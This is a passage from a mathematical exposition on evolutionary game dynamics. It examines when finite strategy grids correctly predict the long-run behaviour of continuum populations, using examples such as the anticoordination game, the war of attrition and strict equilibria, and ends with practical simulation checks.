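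With ten strategies, the bound for Smith's rule is nearly 3. If all candidates share the same non-decreasing response to gains, a ratio below (n − 1)/(n − 2) is always enough, but this is 2 for three strategies and 1.125 for ten. If responses differ between candidates, the bound can be 1, which allows no difference in rates. Kara and Martins give an example of this with three strategies, in which players respond to the square of the gain from one candidate and to the gain itself from the other two.

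They illustrate the result with industrial and automotive buyers of memory chips, who choose among three manufacturers. The illustrative failure rates differ by a factor of at most 5/3 for industrial buyers and 2 for automotive ones, well below 9.4. All industrial buyers end up buying from the second manufacturer and all automotive buyers from the third. Smoothing the response of prices to demand, with a time constant of 5, does not change this outcome because each manufacturer's price depends only on the demand for its own chips, so the game has no cyclic part like that of Rock–Paper–Scissors.

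The bound is sufficient for δ-passivity but may not be necessary. Kara and Martins could not construct a protocol of this kind that exceeds the bound and is not δ-passive. If revision rates in a model differ by more than the bound, this proof does not apply, but play may still converge.

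## When finite grids mislead about the long run

A fine enough grid follows the continuum solution up to any fixed time T, but how fine it must be may depend on T. A modeller who runs a simulation until it settles works in the opposite order, fixing n and letting t grow. The order can matter. For example, e^(−t/n) tends to one as n grows with t fixed, but to zero as t grows with n fixed. If the distance to equilibrium behaves like this, every grid population converges to equilibrium, but the continuum population never gets any closer to it.

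### Choice mobility

Suppose that on a grid of n strategies the shares x_n(t) converge to a limit x̄_n. Anderson calls the collection of grid solutions choice-mobile if

r(t) = sup_n ‖x_n(t) − x̄_n‖₁ → 0 as t → ∞,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between shares. After a long enough wait, all grids must be close to their limits at the same time. Otherwise the collection suffers from choice paralysis: there are grids on which players take arbitrarily long to settle.

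The choice of norm can determine whether a disturbance seems to vanish on fine grids. Suppose the limit is uniform over n strategies, and half of them have 50 per cent more players than in the limit while the other half have 50 per cent fewer. The ‖·‖₁ distance from the limit is 0.5 for every n, but the Euclidean distance is 0.5/√n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Anderson's Theorem 2 states that under choice mobility, and the conditions of the finite-time theorem, the grids give the right long-run prediction. The proof is short. Let μ_n(t) and μ̄_n be the population states with shares x_n(t) and x̄_n. By the triangle inequality,

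d_BL(μ̄_n, μ(t)) ≤ d_BL(μ̄_n, μ_n(t)) + d_BL(μ_n(t), μ(t)).

The first term on the right is at most r(t), because d_BL never exceeds the ‖·‖₁ distance. The second term tends to zero as n grows at any fixed t, by the finite-time theorem. For large n, the grid's limit is therefore within about r(t) of the continuum population at time t, and r(t) tends to zero.

Anderson concludes that if either μ(t) or μ̄_n converges weakly, the other converges to the same limit, but under his assumptions both always converge. The limits of any two fine grids are each within about r(t) of μ(t), so they are within about 2r(t) of each other. This holds for every t, so the grid limits approach a common state μ̄, and d_BL(μ(t), μ̄) ≤ r(t).

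Continuous Hawk–Dove under the replicator dynamic is choice-mobile when the starting density is proportional to e^(4s). The shares on each grid approach the uniform distribution, and with n strategies, small deviations from it shrink at rate (1 − 1/n²)/6. This rate is 0.125 with two strategies, 0.165 with ten and never above 0.167, so finer grids do not slow convergence. The proof of Theorem 2 uses only convergence over finite times, so it also covers the replicator dynamic.

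### The anticoordination game

Anderson's example of choice paralysis is a game on [0, 1] in which a player loses 1 against an opponent with exactly the same strategy and gets 0 otherwise. On a grid, strategy i earns −x_i, and the replicator dynamic is

ẋ_i = x_i(Σ_j x_j² − x_i).

Popular strategies earn less, so any population that starts with every strategy in use converges to equal shares. Let x_i = 1/n + y_i with y_i small. Then Σ_j x_j² is 1/n up to terms of second order, and

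ẏ_i ≈ −y_i/n.

With n strategies, disturbances shrink like e^(−t/n). At t = 10, 37 per cent of a disturbance remains with ten strategies and 99 per cent with a thousand.

Larger disturbances are just as slow. Suppose that the strategies in the lower half of the interval start with shares (1 + δ)/n and those in the upper half with (1 − δ)/n. The equation then reduces to

δ̇ = −δ(1 − δ²)/n,

and reducing δ from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about 2.4n time units. This is 24 units for ten strategies and about 2,400 for a thousand. Anderson uses a different starting distribution, which for some n leaves part of the strategies with no players at all. The replicator dynamic cannot bring those strategies back, so on these grids the population does not converge to equal shares.

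On the continuum, a population with a density has no positive share of players at any single strategy, so everybody earns 0 and the population stays where it starts instead of moving to the uniform distribution that all the grids predict. It is still at a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy earns more than 0. Each grid has only one equilibrium with all strategies in use, whereas on the continuum every density is an equilibrium. The grids therefore mislead about which equilibrium the population reaches.

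Smith's rule gives the same result if each grid strategy has weight 1/n as a candidate. Disturbances again shrink like e^(−t/n), and the continuum population does not move. With the usual weight of one per strategy, disturbances shrink like e^(−t) for every n. The population then appears mobile on every grid, but only because players on finer grids consider more candidates per unit of time.

### Replacing the jump with a smooth payoff

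The finite-time theorem does not cover the anticoordination game, because the game's payoff is discontinuous. The grids are still accurate over any fixed time, because the population on a fine grid hardly moves either. Anderson states that the example extends to smooth payoffs in which players lose h(|s − s′|), where h is a bump that equals 1 at distance zero and vanishes beyond some distance. He argues that the initial speed still falls like 1/n if the bump is close enough to the original payoff.

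He does not work out what the continuum population does when the bump stays fixed. Suppose the bump falls in a straight line from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 0.1, and players are spread evenly over [0, 1]. Players in the middle then lose 0.1 on average, but a player at either end loses only 0.05 because it has neighbours on one side only. (Rounding the bump's corners makes it smooth and barely changes these numbers.) The strategies at the ends therefore gain players, so the continuum population does move.

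Joining the ends of the interval to form a circle separates the effect of n from the effect of the ends. The uniform distribution is then a rest point, and the table gives the rates at which small disturbances shrink under the replicator dynamic. A broad disturbance has more players on one side of the circle than on the other. In an alternating disturbance, every second strategy has slightly more players than under the uniform distribution, and the rest have slightly fewer.

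| n | Original payoff, any disturbance | Bump, broad disturbance | Bump, alternating disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 110 | 0.0091 | 0.097 | 0.00083 |
| 1,010 | 0.00099 | 0.097 | 0.0000098 |

With a fixed bump, a broad disturbance disappears equally fast on all fine grids and on the continuum. For the speed to keep falling like 1/n, the bump would have to shrink with each refinement of the grid so that it stayed narrower than the gap between strategies. But then each grid would belong to a different game, and there would be no single continuum game for them to approximate.

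With a fixed bump, an alternating disturbance does lead to choice paralysis, because neighbouring strategies compete with almost the same opponents and so earn almost the same payoffs. With 1,010 strategies, about nine-tenths of a small disturbance remains at t = 10,000. The prediction still holds, because the alternating starting states converge weakly to the uniform distribution as n grows. The continuum population stays at that distribution, and the grid populations approach it. Choice mobility is therefore sufficient but not necessary for agreement.

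### Slow in one distance, fast in another

Choice mobility also fails in simpler games where finite grids predict the long run correctly. An example is the game in which firms earn −(s − 0.5)² at price s and start with evenly spread prices. Under the replicator dynamic, the continuum population converges weakly to 0.5, and so does the population on any grid that contains 0.5. But with 101 prices, firms at the prices next to 0.5 earn only 0.0001 less than those at 0.5, and at t = 5,000 just 40 per cent of firms charge exactly 0.5. With 1,001 prices, the figure is 4 per cent. At any fixed time, the ‖·‖₁ distance from the limit is therefore close to its maximum of 2 on sufficiently fine grids.

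By the same time, the average distance of prices from 0.5 is below 0.01 on both grids. A modeller would rightly say that the market has settled. The proof of Theorem 2 uses ‖·‖₁ only to bound d_BL, so the weaker condition

sup_n d_BL(μ_n(t), μ̄_n) → 0 as t → ∞

is enough. The pricing game satisfies it, and so does the alternating disturbance on the circle. The anticoordination game does not, because its broad disturbances remain large in d_BL too. For games whose populations concentrate on a single strategy, this version is much more useful.

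### A smooth game with different limits

Grids and the continuum can disagree even when payoffs are continuous. The earlier game with payoff (s − ½)(2s′ − 1), for example, satisfies all the conditions of the finite-time theorem. On the continuum, an evenly spread population stays at rest.

With equal shares on the grid 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, the average is ½ + 1/(2n), which is slightly too high. Under the replicator dynamic, the deviation grows at first like e^(t/6), and eventually everybody plays 1. The average reaches 0.6 after about 18 time units with 100 strategies, 46 with 10,000 and 73 with a million. Every grid is accurate for a while but has the wrong long-run limit.

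In this case the grids may be the better guide to a real population. The uniform distribution is an unstable equilibrium, and no actual population starts exactly there. The continuum solution correctly stays at this equilibrium, but a small change in the initial state would send the population to one end of the interval. A midpoint grid also stays at rest, so a modeller could overlook the instability.

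### The war of attrition

The most elaborate published example concerns the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic. Brown and von Neumann studied it for zero-sum games, and Nash used a discrete-time version in a proof that equilibria exist. The switch rate to a candidate is its excess payoff over the population average, whatever a player earns now, which gives

dμ(B)/dt = ∫_B [F_μ(s) − F̄_μ]_+ dλ(s) − μ(B) ∫_S [F_μ(s) − F̄_μ]_+ dλ(s).

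As Hofbauer, Oechssler and Riedel (2005), in *Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics*, point out, this allows unused strategies to enter, unlike the replicator dynamic.

Anderson and colleagues apply the dynamic to the original war of attrition, with a prize of 1 and a time limit of 2. In equilibrium, players' waiting times have density e^(−s) up to 1.5, nobody plans to leave between 1.5 and 2, and the remaining e^(−3/2), or 22.3 per cent, wait until exactly 2. The game is monotone on every grid, so every grid population converges to the grid's equilibrium. They report that the continuum population does not converge. Their evidence is the average of a test function that is zero up to 1.5 and rises linearly to 1 at time 2. This average is 0.223 in equilibrium, but it falls to zero in their simulations from four different starting states.

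They also repeat an intuitive argument from Hofbauer and colleagues that if λ is uniform, the single time 2 has weight zero as a candidate, so the dynamic cannot create a positive share of players there. That is true, but it does not rule out weak convergence, because a density can become more and more concentrated just below 2, as the firms' prices do around 0.5.

The simulation does not settle the matter because it runs on a grid, and grid populations converge to equilibrium. The sum that Anderson and colleagues plot includes only grid points strictly below 2. If 2 is a grid point, the sum leaves out the players who should account for the 0.223, and it falls to zero even though the grid population has reached equilibrium.

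A result by Hofbauer and colleagues in fact rules out a fall to zero on the continuum. They prove that in monotone games with bounded payoffs, continuous or not, the dynamic's storage function

H(μ) = ½ ∫ [F_μ(s) − F̄_μ]²_+ dλ(s)

decreases to zero along every solution. Suppose that nobody waits longer than 1.5. A player who does so wins every contest and earns 1 minus the average waiting time. The population average is ½ minus the average of the shorter of two waiting times. The difference between these payoffs is

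½ − ½ × (average gap between two players' waiting times).

For times between 0 and 1.5, the average gap is at most 0.75, so waiting longer than 1.5 earns a payoff at least 1/8 above the average. H is then at least ½ × ½ × (1/8)² = 1/256. Hofbauer and colleagues show that for uniform λ, H is continuous in the weak topology. If the test average fell to zero, the population would approach states where nobody waits longer than 1.5, and H could not tend to zero.

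Convergence to equilibrium does not follow either, because the dynamic has other rest points. In one of them, 5 per cent of players leave at once, 74 per cent have waiting times with density 0.95e^(−s) between 0 and about 1.53, and 21 per cent hold out until the time limit of 2. The average payoff is 0.05, and no time strictly between 0 and 2 gives more. Waiting until 2 gives about 0.056, but revising players never draw that time as a candidate. Hofbauer and colleagues add a small point weight at the time limit to λ and prove that the population then always converges to the equilibrium. A grid that contains the time limit also gives it such a weight. With uniform λ alone, it is still unclear whether the grids mislead in this game.

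### Strict equilibria on the continuum

At a strict Nash equilibrium, anyone who deviates alone is worse off. Such an equilibrium always attracts nearby populations under the replicator dynamic when there are finitely many strategies, but Oechssler and Riedel showed in 2001 that it may not when there is a continuum of strategies. In their example, everyone plays 1 in equilibrium. Against an opponent who plays 1, strategy x earns 1 − |x − 1|. Against any other opponent, strategy 1 earns 0 and every other strategy earns 1.

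If 2 per cent of players switch to 1.01, they earn 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 = 0.9902 while the rest earn 0.98, so the deviation spreads to the whole population. On a grid with spacing 1/n, a player who makes the smallest possible deviation earns 1/n less against the majority, and the deviation spreads only if the deviators' share exceeds 1/(n + 1), which is 9 per cent with n = 10 and 0.1 per cent with n = 1,000. The equilibrium is stable on every grid, but the share of deviators it can withstand approaches zero as n grows.

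This game has discontinuous payoffs. Oechssler and Riedel (2002) extended the analysis to the weak topology, where instability can also occur with smooth payoffs. For example, 0 is a strict equilibrium of the game with payoff 3xy − x², but on a grid with spacing d that contains 0, the population leaves 0 once more than a third of the players move one step up. This disturbance has size d/3 in d_BL, so it also shrinks as the grid gets finer.

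Hofbauer and colleagues find that 0 is unstable in this game under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic as well, but movement away from it can be extremely slow. If everybody plays 0.01, only strategies between 0.01 and 0.02 earn more than the average, and only slightly more. With candidate strategies drawn at density one, players switch at a total rate of 0.01³/6, or about once per player in six million time units. On a grid with spacing 0.01, there is no strategy between 0.01 and 0.02, so nobody switches, and the state is an equilibrium even though it is not one on the continuum.

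Price competition between firms selling identical products raises a related difficulty. According to Oechssler and Riedel, Hehenkamp proved that with a finite list of prices the replicator dynamic always leads to the price just above marginal cost. On a continuum there is no such price, and the only equilibrium is marginal cost, which fails the standard static test for evolutionary stability. Oechssler and Riedel showed only that prices below marginal cost disappear, and conjectured that firms gather near the equilibrium. The grid prediction is plausible, but nobody has derived it from the continuum equation.

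### Checks on a long simulation

The simplest check is to double the number of strategies and compare how long the population takes to settle. The table gives the time the grid population takes under the replicator dynamic to come within a d_BL distance of 0.1 of its own long-run limit. Hawk–Dove starts with density proportional to e^(4s). The anticoordination game starts with a share of 1.5/n on each strategy in the lower half and 0.5/n on each in the upper half. The other two games start with equal shares. The pricing game uses 101 and 201 strategies so that 0.5 is on the grid.

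| Game | n = 100 | n = 200 | Same limit on the continuum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Hawk–Dove | 7.8 | 7.8 | yes |
| Pricing around 0.5 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| Anticoordination | 28 | 56 | no |
| (s − ½)(2s′ − 1), grid 1/n, …, 1 | 34 | 38.5 | no |

A time that doubles when n doubles is a clear warning. The last row is easier to miss because the time grows only with the logarithm of n. Doubling n three or four times would show that each doubling adds about the same amount to the time. Shifting the grid by half a cell or slightly changing the initial shares also helps. If the long-run limit then changes a lot, the starting state is near an unstable equilibrium or on the border between two basins of attraction.

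The modeller should also look for jumps in the payoffs, especially where strategies coincide or cross a threshold. A jump removes both the finite-time and the long-run guarantees. If the grid's limit puts a positive share of players on a single strategy, the modeller should also check that strategy's weight in the reference measure, which may be positive on the grid but zero on the continuum, as at the time limit in the war of attrition.

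These checks can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because the settling time may start to grow only on grids finer than any the modeller has tried. In a monotone game with sufficiently continuous payoffs and an impartial protocol, convergence can be proved for the continuum itself, and the modeller needs the grid only to calculate where the equilibrium lies and how quickly the population approaches it.
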